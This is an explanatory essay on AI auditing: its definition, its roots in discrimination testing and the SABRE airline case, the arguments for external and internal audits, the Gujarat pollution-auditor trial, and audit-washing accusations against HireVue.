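# Auditing AI systems: the reasons for it and the five steps of an audit

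## What an AI audit is and where the practice came from

An AI audit is a rigorous and systematic evaluation of an AI system against a stated claim, expectation or standard. Regulators, journalists, academics, consulting firms and AI companies themselves audit systems ranging from hiring software and search engines to chatbots. They usually want to know whether a system does what its maker promises, or whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. The practice grew out of field experiments in which civil-rights groups and social scientists tested landlords and employers for racial discrimination. Researchers began applying the method to algorithms in the early 2010s.

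### The definition, part by part

*Auditing AI*, a short book that MIT Press published in April 2026, defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" attached to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). The book's eleven authors, who sign as the Marquand House Collective, come from computer science, law, history, sociology and journalism.

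In a recent example, a University of Pennsylvania lab run by Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, tested chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, on US abortion law. That law varies by state, procedure and week of pregnancy. According to Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the lab built a dataset of correct legal answers, collected thousands of chatbot responses to questions that real people might ask, and scored the responses against the dataset. Accuracy averaged about 78% across the 50 states. It was lower in states with greater restrictions, falling to 44% in North Dakota, and reached 99% in Vermont.

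The work was systematic because the lab covered every state and counted both right and wrong answers. Someone who asked only about Vermont would have thought the system performed well. Coverage matters even more when a system personalises its output, because a user who sees something strange cannot tell whether it is rare or typical. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) argues that a single odd YouTube recommendation could have any number of causes and is a problem only if it is part of a widespread pattern.

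It was an evaluation because it reached a judgement based on evidence. Without such a judgement, even a thorough description of how chatbots work would not have been an audit.

The lab used state law to determine the correct answers. Its test also rested on an expectation that people in North Dakota should be able to rely on a chatbot as much as people in Vermont. In the book's terms, an auditor can judge a system against a claim, a standard or an expectation. A claim is something the maker has said, for instance that a content filter treats all users alike. A standard is a written rule, such as a statute or a technical norm. An expectation may exist only in people's minds. One of the book's examples, retold in HASTAC's *Auditing AI*, is Life Years from Transplant, a formula for deciding which patients should get a kidney first. Auditors measured how its results differed by age, gender, geography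 and race, and their findings led to an argument about who deserves the chance to live longer.

"Expectation" is the loosest word in the definition and probably the one that causes the most trouble. An auditor can hold a company to an expectation it never accepted, and the dispute then shifts from the finding to the standard. Something like this happened with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited it in 2016 and reported racial disparities. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l’IA*, notes that the book presents this investigation as a model of methodical work, but Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, a university lecture, mention a continuing debate about whether ProPublica chose the right metric. Stating the standard openly does not end such disputes, but it lets readers see what they are about. The *Glossary of Terms* from the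 US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) includes openness in its definition, describing an audit as an evaluation against "transparent criteria".

### Benchmarks, red teams, impact assessments and accountants

People who work on AI policy sometimes use "audit", "red teaming" and "impact assessment" as synonyms, and sometimes use the same word for very different activities. Bogen warns in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that legislators who leave the terms vague may pass a requirement that looks like oversight but achieves little.

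A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. By itself, the Penn lab's 78% is a benchmark score. A buyer could use it to rank chatbots, but not to decide whether 78% is good enough, or for whom. It became part of an audit because the lab also asked whether people in every state could rely on the answers. The distinction between a benchmark and an audit is not sharp, though. Bogen counts a single metric with a pass mark as one useful form of assessment, close to a true-or-false test. CDT (2025), a report from the lab Bogen founded at the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that a check against a defined standard can be very effective in prompting specific action.

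In red teaming, people deliberately provoke or attack a system to see what goes wrong. Bogen notes that some practitioners use the term for an open-ended search for unforeseen risks, and others for a close investigation of one known line of attack. A red team that gets a chatbot to produce something dangerous has proved that the failure is possible, but has usually learned little about how often ordinary users will encounter it. An auditor needs to know that frequency to check most claims. But if a company has said that its model will *never* do something, a single instance refutes the claim.

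An impact assessment is mostly a forecast of whom an AI system might affect and what harm it might do, often written before anyone uses the system. An auditor can test these predictions.

The shared name makes the comparison with accountancy the most misleading. A company under financial audit has to give the auditor its records, whereas Metaxa told Penn Engineering that AI auditors typically work from the outside, without the company's consent or cooperation. Metaxa even describes AI audits as a way of understanding systems without direct access to their internals. That is narrower than the book's definition, which doesn't specify how much access auditors have, and it describes present conditions better than the concept. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits of the most capable models to work much more like financial ones, with "deep, secure access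 to non-public information".

### Cases near the edge

Suppose a user in North Dakota posts a screenshot of a chatbot getting abortion law wrong, and a million people share it. The complaint has a legal standard behind it and may be entirely correct, but it isn't an audit, because it concerns one answer that the user picked out for being bad. It does give an auditor a hypothesis. Some researchers use the word "audit" more broadly. Head and Metaxa cite work from 2021 on "everyday auditing", in which ordinary users notice harmful behaviour and draw attention to it. Their example is an AI filter on TikTok that redraws photographs as manga; users found, among other things, that it had put a person into a picture of an empty hallway. Users come close to an audit when they collect and compare many such pictures rather than only sharing them.

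Suppose a vendor of hiring software advertises a fairness score of 0.95. A buyer can't do much with the number without knowing what it measures, which applicants the vendor tested and what score would have counted as a failure. If the vendor supplies this information and did the work carefully, the test is an audit by the book's definition. Others would not call it one. NTIA reserves "audit" for independent evaluations, and its *Independent Evaluations* quotes a commenter who called self-certification by developers "a clear conflict of interest". Diakopoulos draws the line inside the company, between a product team checking its own work, which is "evaluation" or "assurance", and a check by another unit, whose value depends on that unit's power and independence. The book's wider definition seems more practical because it separates two questions that people tend to confuse, whether the auditor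 worked properly and whether outsiders have reason to believe the result.

The third case is a reviewer who reads the documentation, interviews the staff and completes a forty-item checklist, but never puts an input into the system. Whether this is an audit depends on the company's claim. Records and interviews are good evidence that a human looks at every automated rejection, and Diakopoulos points out that audits of governance often rely on qualitative methods of this sort. They cannot show that the software does not disadvantage older applicants. A review of procedures becomes a problem when a company offers it as proof of how its software behaves. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* reports that commenters feared "rote checklist compliance" and audit-washing, which is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look approved. Checklists can include testing, however. The *Checklist for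 AI Auditing* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), has a section on bias testing and an optional adversarial audit.

### Who does the auditing, and what they can see

The auditee is the organisation whose system is being audited. In an internal, or first-party, audit, the auditors are the auditee's own employees. In an external audit they are outsiders, and the audit is second-party if the auditee hires them and third-party if they are independent of it. The difference can matter a good deal because an outside firm under contract may have to accept limits on what it publishes and when, as Bogen notes, whereas an academic or a journalist may have no agreement with the company. Usage varies, and Brundage and colleagues speak of "third-party" auditors while discussing arrangements in which the auditee pays, so a reader who meets the term should check who paid and who controlled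 publication.

Audits also differ in how much the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. The Penn lab's test needed no more than this, and Brundage and colleagues report that most current third-party evaluations are limited to it. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect internals such as the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour). Brundage and colleagues add a gray-box level in between, where the auditor sees some intermediate material, such as the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer, but not the weights.

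The level of access an audit needs depends on its question. An auditor can test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests by sending it some. Diakopoulos observes that having the weights helps if the question is whether a little further training would remove the refusals. Greater access does not guarantee understanding, though. Sandvig and colleagues report that Reddit published much of the code that ranks its posts, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. They add that the investigators ended up feeding data into the code and watching what came out.

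### From housing testers to algorithms

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces audit studies to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations worked with researchers to document racial discrimination because the law gave them little to use except information. Sandvig and colleagues trace them instead to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. The department sponsored large audits in which Black and white testers, matched as closely as possible, went to the same landlords and agents and recorded how each fared. Community groups helped run the audits, and the results influenced federal policy.

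Paired testing had weaknesses. Two people always differ in more than race, however carefully researchers match their height, clothes and manner. The testers also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally act in ways that produced the result they expected. Because testers are expensive, studies used few pairs, so one badly matched pair could distort the findings.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided these problems by sending résumés instead of people. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. They took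 the first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names like Maurice and Jerome that people did not clearly associate with one race. They counted the employers who called or e-mailed to offer an interview.

| Résumés | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (2,435 per group) | 9.65% | 6.45% | 1.50 |
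| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 1.37 |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 1.61 |
| Boston | 11.63% | 7.76% | 1.50 |
| Chicago | 8.06% | 5.40% | 1.49 |

Since chance assigned the names, nothing else can explain the gap of 3.2 percentage points. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a white name was worth about eight years of it. A stronger résumé helped white applicants noticeably and Black applicants hardly at all. (White names drew 50% more callbacks, which means that Black names drew a third fewer. Vecchione and colleagues, retelling the experiment, turn this into "about 50% less likely", which is a slip.)

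The results also show why an audit has to be systematic. At 83% of the advertisements no applicant got a callback, so a real applicant named Lakisha Washington who heard nothing could not have known why. The gap appears only when many applications are compared. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured callbacks and not job offers or wages, that an employer might not notice what a name implies, and that many people find work through acquaintances rather than advertisements.

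Software had come under similar suspicion two decades earlier. American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised booking system, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the country were using it to book flights on most airlines. Employees at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best one. They began choosing ranking criteria that favoured American's own flights, a practice they called "screen science". Rival airlines and travel agents saw that the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. The rivals compiled data on the pattern, in what Penn Engineering calls one of the earliest known AI audits, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, opened an investigation in 1983. It is hard to say how rigorous the rivals' work was, because Sandvig and colleagues write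 only that agents and competitors "noticed". No rule on displays existed yet, so the rivals judged SABRE against the expectation that a system listing everyone's flights would rank them on their merits.

American's president, Robert Crandall, testified that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. (Sandvig and colleagues place the testimony before Congress, HASTAC before the Board.) *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, confirms that displays could be strongly biased until the Board issued rules in 1984. Those rules let anyone who asked learn the criteria a system used to order flights and the weight of each. United Airlines, which owned a competing system, challenged the rules in the Seventh Circuit and lost (*United Air Lines v. CAB*, 1985). The rules lasted twenty years (Federal Register, 2004).

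Sandvig and colleagues brought the two histories together in a paper for a Seattle conference in May 2014. Others had already run similar tests. In 2013, for instance, Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when someone searched for a Black-sounding name. The paper turned such one-off investigations into a programme. Starting from SABRE, they argued that researchers should examine online platforms as social scientists had examined landlords and employers, by trying many inputs and comparing the results. They sketched five audit designs, from reading disclosed code to recruiting crowds of users.

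Sandvig and colleagues also expected AI audits to differ from the housing studies of the 1970s, which measured how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so that no single landlord mattered much. An audit of search engines is in effect an audit of Google, whose market share in some countries was as high as 98%. Because such an audit focuses on an identifiable company with lawyers and a strong interest in the outcome, they predicted organised corporate opposition, especially from companies that were guilty.

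The word "audit" has since come to be used more broadly. In social science, an audit study is an experiment in which the researcher changes one thing and measures the effect. Vecchione and colleagues found that people call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including studies that only observe outcomes. The subject matter now also includes questions unrelated to race or sex. Head and Metaxa, for example, see a fair question for an audit in the popular rumour that Uber charges more when a customer's phone battery is low.

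## The argument for outside auditors

People audit AI systems for several reasons. Diakopoulos collects six from *Auditing AI* and from a paper on how much access auditors need, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024):

- To improve a product and reduce the developer's own risk, as software companies do when they search their code for security holes.
- To contest a decision or a claim. A rejected job applicant can argue far better with evidence of how the software treats similar people.
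- To enforce the law, since regulators cannot apply rules to AI without some way of testing whether companies comply.
- To certify that a system meets a standard, for instance on privacy, that customers care about even where no law demands it.
- To show what values a system embodies. The auditors of the kidney formula Life Years from Transplant asked which predictors it used and how its designers had chosen them, according to HASTAC.
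- To inform policy. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit outside investigations of algorithms with congressional hearings, lawsuits and voluntary moratoriums.

A company's own staff can audit its product to improve it, but most other purposes of an audit depend on people outside the company believing the result. Cen and Alur draw a comparison with the car industry, where manufacturers measure the fuel economy of their own vehicles and the US Environmental Protection Agency audits the figures. The publisher of *Auditing AI*, quoted in the ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released*, promises changes that "benefit companies and the public alike", but outside auditors matter most where the interests of companies and the public differ.

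The case for them rests on four premises:

1. AI systems cause harms that users cannot see one case at a time.
2. Developers have reasons to overlook or hide these harms.
3. Outsiders can detect them.
4. The findings let someone with power act.

Together the premises support outside audits as an addition to developers' own checks. They do not settle which systems are worth the expense.

### Harms that no single user can see

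In *AI Auditing*, a note in a Harvard law journal, Farley and Lansang (2025) imagine a regional insurer that sets its premiums with AI and advertises "the fairest rates possible". Some customers complain of high quotes, but each knows only their own. An auditor who submits a set of test applications finds that people in certain parts of town consistently pay more. With access to the company's systems, the auditor also learns that they pay more because the AI relies on old data, from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more reported accidents.

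The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested vendors' facial recognition software for years, but it compared error rates between demographic groups only after outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. Raji and colleagues report that the institute then found the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Someone the software confuses with a stranger can't work out its error rate from that one mistake.

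Some harms, however, are obvious from a single case, without an audit. In October 2023 a Microsoft system placed a poll beside a *Guardian* story about a woman's death, asking readers to guess how she had died. The newspaper protested, and Microsoft switched off its polls on news articles. Inspectors can also use complaints to decide where to look. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections.

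But people can complain only if they know that something went wrong and that software had a part in it. Organisations rarely disclose their use of algorithms, Raji and colleagues note, and some groups complain less than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, report fewer problems with their streets. So the premise is true of harms that show up only in comparisons and of decisions that people do not know a machine has made, but not of everything that AI gets wrong.

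### Why developers might not look

American Airlines biased SABRE's display because the bias sold tickets. Other faults bring in no money. A chatbot that misstates abortion law earns its maker nothing, so HASTAC's reviewer overgeneralizes in concluding that today's AI systems, too, serve the companies that built them and not their users. Companies probably leave faults in place more often because they are reluctant to look for them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) draws on a survey of 152 people involved in AI auditing and ten interviews. The head of internal audit at a social media company told the researchers that companies avoid investigating their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said that lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm".

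Employees who look for problems may not be free to speak about them. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to its product plans. Even when no one suppresses anything, a company's choice of questions can be skewed toward its customers. A company that makes policing software naturally focuses on the police departments that use it, but the people those departments police may want something quite different.

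But developers also have good reasons to find faults. Bad products lose customers and attract lawsuits, and in 2018 Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found that it discriminated against women. The premise still holds, because it requires only that a developer's interests sometimes conflict with those of the people affected, and that outsiders cannot tell when. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls this an information asymmetry, in which the party that acts knows the details and everyone else often depends on its cooperation to learn them. If the insurer announced that it had checked its premiums and found nothing, its customers could not know whether it had looked carefully, or at all.

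### What outsiders can find, and when

The Penn lab's test of chatbots and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS both show that outsiders can detect patterns without the company's help. They usually do so only after a system's release because, as Diakopoulos points out, external auditors can examine it earlier only if the developer tells them about it and invites them, or if a law gives them access. By the time they find a harm, people have already suffered it. Audits after release have the advantage of measuring how the system actually affected people. But for rare or very dangerous failures, they still come too late, so auditors would need access before release.

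Access is a more persistent problem. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors said they lacked the data or technical access they needed, while no first-party auditors did. Each group had at most 16 people. Outsiders who collect their own data take legal risks. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups. A US federal court ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the main American anti-hacking law, but a journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the law is still a worry for people doing this work.

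Cen and Alur reply that auditors should get at least black-box access, which has several advantages. Whatever the auditor observes comes from the system itself, so the company cannot blame something else. The same test works on different systems and still works after the developer changes a system's internals. It is comparatively cheap, and the auditor can run it before release. Cen and Alur concede that black-box access cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that it may not supply the evidence a court would want. In the insurance example, test applications alone would have uncovered the higher prices but not the old data that caused them.

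Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in other industries, such as finance, health care and transport, and found that all of them give auditors some way to see confidential information.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that an auditor who looks inside a system may expose what makes it valuable. Lawmakers have taken this concern seriously. California's privacy act, for example, requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but lets them withhold trade secrets. Black-box access avoids much of the problem because the auditor sees no more of the system's inner workings than a customer does.

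For deeper access, Farley and Lansang list several remedies. Auditors can sign non-disclosure agreements. They can delay publication until a secret has lost some of its commercial value. A government can license them. A company may also be able to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. (Auditors have secrets too, and may not want rivals to learn their methods.)

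The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whose work Farley and Lansang discuss, offers a more radical answer. She argues that the state can limit the right to a trade secret because the state grants that right. In 1919 the US Supreme Court held that a seller has no constitutional right to withhold fair information about what the buyer is getting. In 1937 it upheld a law that made fertiliser producers print a chemical analysis on every package. Farley and Lansang do not expect courts to apply this view to AI any time soon.

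The need to protect trade secrets justifies controlling who sees what, but it is a weak reason to have no outside audit. The usual solution is a non-disclosure agreement, which can also prevent auditors from disclosing what they find.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit one of its products. ORCAA concluded that the product met the legal standard for non-discrimination. According to Farley and Lansang, ORCAA had neither evaluated the models most likely to show bias nor analysed the data behind the recommendations. HireVue placed the full report under a non-disclosure agreement, so ORCAA could not respond when critics called the audit misleading.

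Pymetrics, another hiring company, was more open. It gave academic auditors its code, and they published their methods and results in a paper. But pymetrics funded the work and helped frame the questions, and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers signed an open letter objecting when the company marketed the work as a "third-party audit".

Neither case proves that an auditor distorted the findings, but evidence from other fields makes the suspicion reasonable. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners tend to abandon emissions-testing stations that fail their vehicles. They also cite an analysis of almost 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. NTIA and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) make independence part of the definition of an audit, but this only changes what a compromised audit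 is called and doesn't make the auditor more independent.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on payment comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. (They call the auditors "third-party", although the factories hired them.)

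Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings to the regulator. Plants chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

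The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
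- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and droplets in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

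| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that passed in audits but not in repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not simply a result of honest auditors moving to the better-paid work.

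The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, emissions in the reformed group were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the researchers could not distinguish the change in air pollution from chance. A few extremely dirty plants also influenced the average. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

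The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% when the excess was less than half the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor who earns a flat fee, and if plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business.

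In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but they can no longer choose the auditor or bargain over the price, which J-PAL notes is fixed.

### From factories to AI

Any company that hires the people who judge it creates the same conflict of interest, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market without it. But they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. For AI, Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also propose a board to oversee auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron collapsed. The trial makes these proposals sensible, but three differences between the trial and AI auditing weaken the comparison.

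The repeat checks worked because everyone knew what to measure and what the limit was. There is much less agreement in AI auditing. Only 7% of practitioners in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. Checking a well-defined test of an AI system could be easier than sampling wastewater, since a second team can run the same inputs through the same version of the system. But a second measurement won't resolve a dispute over what counts as fair.

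Gujarat also set the format of its audits. Its auditors had falsified numbers, whereas critics of the HireVue audit objected to its narrow scope and restricted publication. Random assignment and a flat fee would not have solved those two problems if HireVue had still decided what ORCAA could examine and publish. Someone other than the auditee also has to decide what the auditor can examine and publish.

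Finally, AI auditors may need a long time to understand a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning a client's affairs takes a lot of work. But a longer assignment gives auditor and client more time to grow friendly, a risk seen in the supplier audits.

The trial provides little evidence about academics and journalists who take no money from the company. They are tempted instead to look for results worth publishing, and no experiment of this kind has measured the effect of that temptation.

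### Someone has to act

Kun defines accountability as a relationship in which a forum can demand information from an agent, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 English barons demand redress from the king and use force if he refused. By this definition, an auditor can supply the information, but even an accurate audit doesn't make the agent accountable unless the forum can impose a sanction.

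Gujarat's audit programme had this problem too. Manufacturers went to court to have the audit requirement scrapped, complaining that the regulator had never acted on the reports, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016). The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use. In 2010, while the researchers' experiment was under way, the High Court kept the programme and ordered the regulator to act on the findings. Pollution later fell among the plants that faced the harshest penalties, which is good evidence that the threat of a sanction matters.

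AI auditors often lack such backing. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 80% had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% had no commitment from the audited organization to fix problems by a set deadline. A company can even use an audit to its advantage. Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a testing method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it collected photographs of faces.

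Even without a regulator, customers can leave, people can sue, and newspapers can embarrass a company into changing its product, as has happened after several published audits. But this pressure is unreliable. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told the researchers that companies agree to audits only under pressure, and that the only pressure at the time was, "sometimes," the risk to their reputations.

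### What auditors ask for

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked respondents to rank 13 possible measures. A law requiring audits came first, followed by a duty to tell people when an automated system makes decisions about them, and then a system for reporting harms. Formal accreditation of auditors ranked near the bottom, although the researchers recommend considering it.

About 95% of the survey's respondents wanted the law to require audits, but this is less striking given who they were. Auditors would gain work from such a law, and most of the other respondents were researchers or advocates. Only 56 of the 152 respondents had carried out an audit, and the great majority lived in the United States or Europe. The survey also dates from 2022, before several of the laws that now require audits took effect.

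The surveyed auditors named reluctant auditees and cost as the two biggest barriers to their work. About half lacked the power to require changes before release, 42% lacked access to reports of harm, and 37% could not publish their findings. Most respondents (82%) thought the law should require some disclosure of results, but they split almost evenly over whether that should mean full reports or a few key figures. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work. Only four provided results, and several blamed client confidentiality.

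They also disagreed about whether the law should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, feared that a vague requirement would attract disingenuous firms selling easy approval. O'Neil worried that legislators would define an audit too narrowly.

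## The argument for internal audits, and its limits

Two years before *Outsider Oversight*, Deborah Raji led a paper that made the case for audits from the inside. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed that a company set up a team of its own employees to check each AI product while their colleagues are still building it. They warned that the work would be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Their argument has three premises:

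1. Insiders can act before release, while the company can still change or abandon the product.
2. Insiders can see the training data, the intermediate versions of a model and the reasons for design decisions, which outsiders rarely can.
3. With that access, they can trace a fault to its cause and to the people able to fix it.

They concluded that internal audits should complement external ones.

One imagined example is a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. An outsider could discover that the camera misses some people's smiles. An internal auditor could also look up the celebrity photographs the engineers used to train the software, see that 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger, and ask for a new version trained on a wider range of faces. In a second imagined example, a client wants software to detect child abuse, and the auditors might advise the company to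 cancel the project.

Insiders can act early, and Amazon's staff found the fault in its hiring algorithm without outside help. But auditors cannot test a product for uses that nobody has thought of. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that got a language model to carry out plans with many steps. No internal audit had tested for this, because people had assumed that models which only produce text could not do it.

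Internal auditors also have better access to information. In the 2022 survey of auditors, only external auditors reported lacking the data they needed. But tracing a fault is harder than the photo booth example suggests. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that AI models blend their data so thoroughly that engineers can hardly change one thing without changing others. The documents that would explain a decision may also not exist, and the auditors may then have to write them.

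Outside auditors can have these advantages too if a company gives them early and deep access, as the hiring firm pymetrics did to a large extent. The premises therefore support giving auditors this access, which is easiest to arrange for employees.

### Internal audit since 2020

In most large companies, internal audit is a department that checks whether the company's controls work, which is a broader job than testing products. It reports to the board so that managers cannot suppress its findings. The profession dates from the 1930s and is standard in banks and listed companies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how the developers of the most capable models could adopt the practice. These developers already hired outsiders to test models for particular dangers and obtained security certificates, but the researchers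 found little evidence that anyone was checking how the companies were run as a whole.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many of the developers have signed, requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the gravest risks. The board must receive the results. Each company can decide whether to assign the assessment to an internal audit department.

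Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things such a department could examine: the models themselves, for instance whether their filters stop dangerous requests; the systems around them, such as the controls on who can copy a model's weights; and governance, including whether a safety committee can stop a release. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid longer.

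An internal audit department may test a company's risk controls or only confirm that staff followed the procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft half marks because the company's safety framework mentions "independent internal audit" without making clear which of these the auditors do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that internal auditors may lack the expertise to judge technical risks.

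### Three objections

Internal auditors judge people who may have power over their careers. Raji and colleagues concede that auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and that staying objective is hard. Reporting to the board helps when a single manager wants to hide a problem, but much less when the whole company profits from it. An auditor at American Airlines who reported the bias in SABRE to the head of the company would have been reporting it to Robert Crandall, who considered that bias the reason for building the system.

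Internal auditors may also measure a product only against the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues recommend this for lack of a better standard, although they know that critics find such principles vague. A principle of "fairness" does not specify how close two groups' error rates have to be, and a company can choose principles it already meets. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example of the problem. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment, which compares the company's conduct with the company's own goals. One such assessment suggested that Google was complying perfectly, during a period in which Google lost several court cases over its services. The assessors were outsiders, so the problem was the standard they used. An internal team can answer much of this objection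 by testing against the law.

The third objection is that a company need not publish what its auditors find. Amazon kept quiet about its hiring algorithm, and according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the public learned of it only when a Reuters reporter uncovered the story years later. Confidentiality does have a possible benefit. A thorough internal audit can produce evidence for a lawsuit, so staff may search harder if their findings will not end up in court. The German Marshall Fund mentions a proposal to protect companies from liability for what their internal audits reveal. But if the findings stay secret, outsiders have to trust the company's account of the result, and other developers cannot learn from the mistake. Raji and colleagues reply that internal audits leave a trail of documents for outsiders to check, but outsiders can check them only if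 the company hands them over.

### Audit-washing

Critics have accused HireVue of audit-washing over its use of an audit by ORCAA, the best-known such accusation against an AI company. In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release quoting ORCAA's conclusion that HireVue's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit was narrower than that quotation suggests. ORCAA had read the documentation for one assessment, used for early-career candidates, and interviewed staff, customers and job seekers.

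HireVue disputes the accusation. It told The Markup, for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), that it had specified the scenario in the press release, that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use, and that it had not limited the auditors' access. Brookings nonetheless concludes that HireVue misrepresented the audit. If it did, the washing was in the publicity, and ORCAA's review could still have been useful to HireVue.

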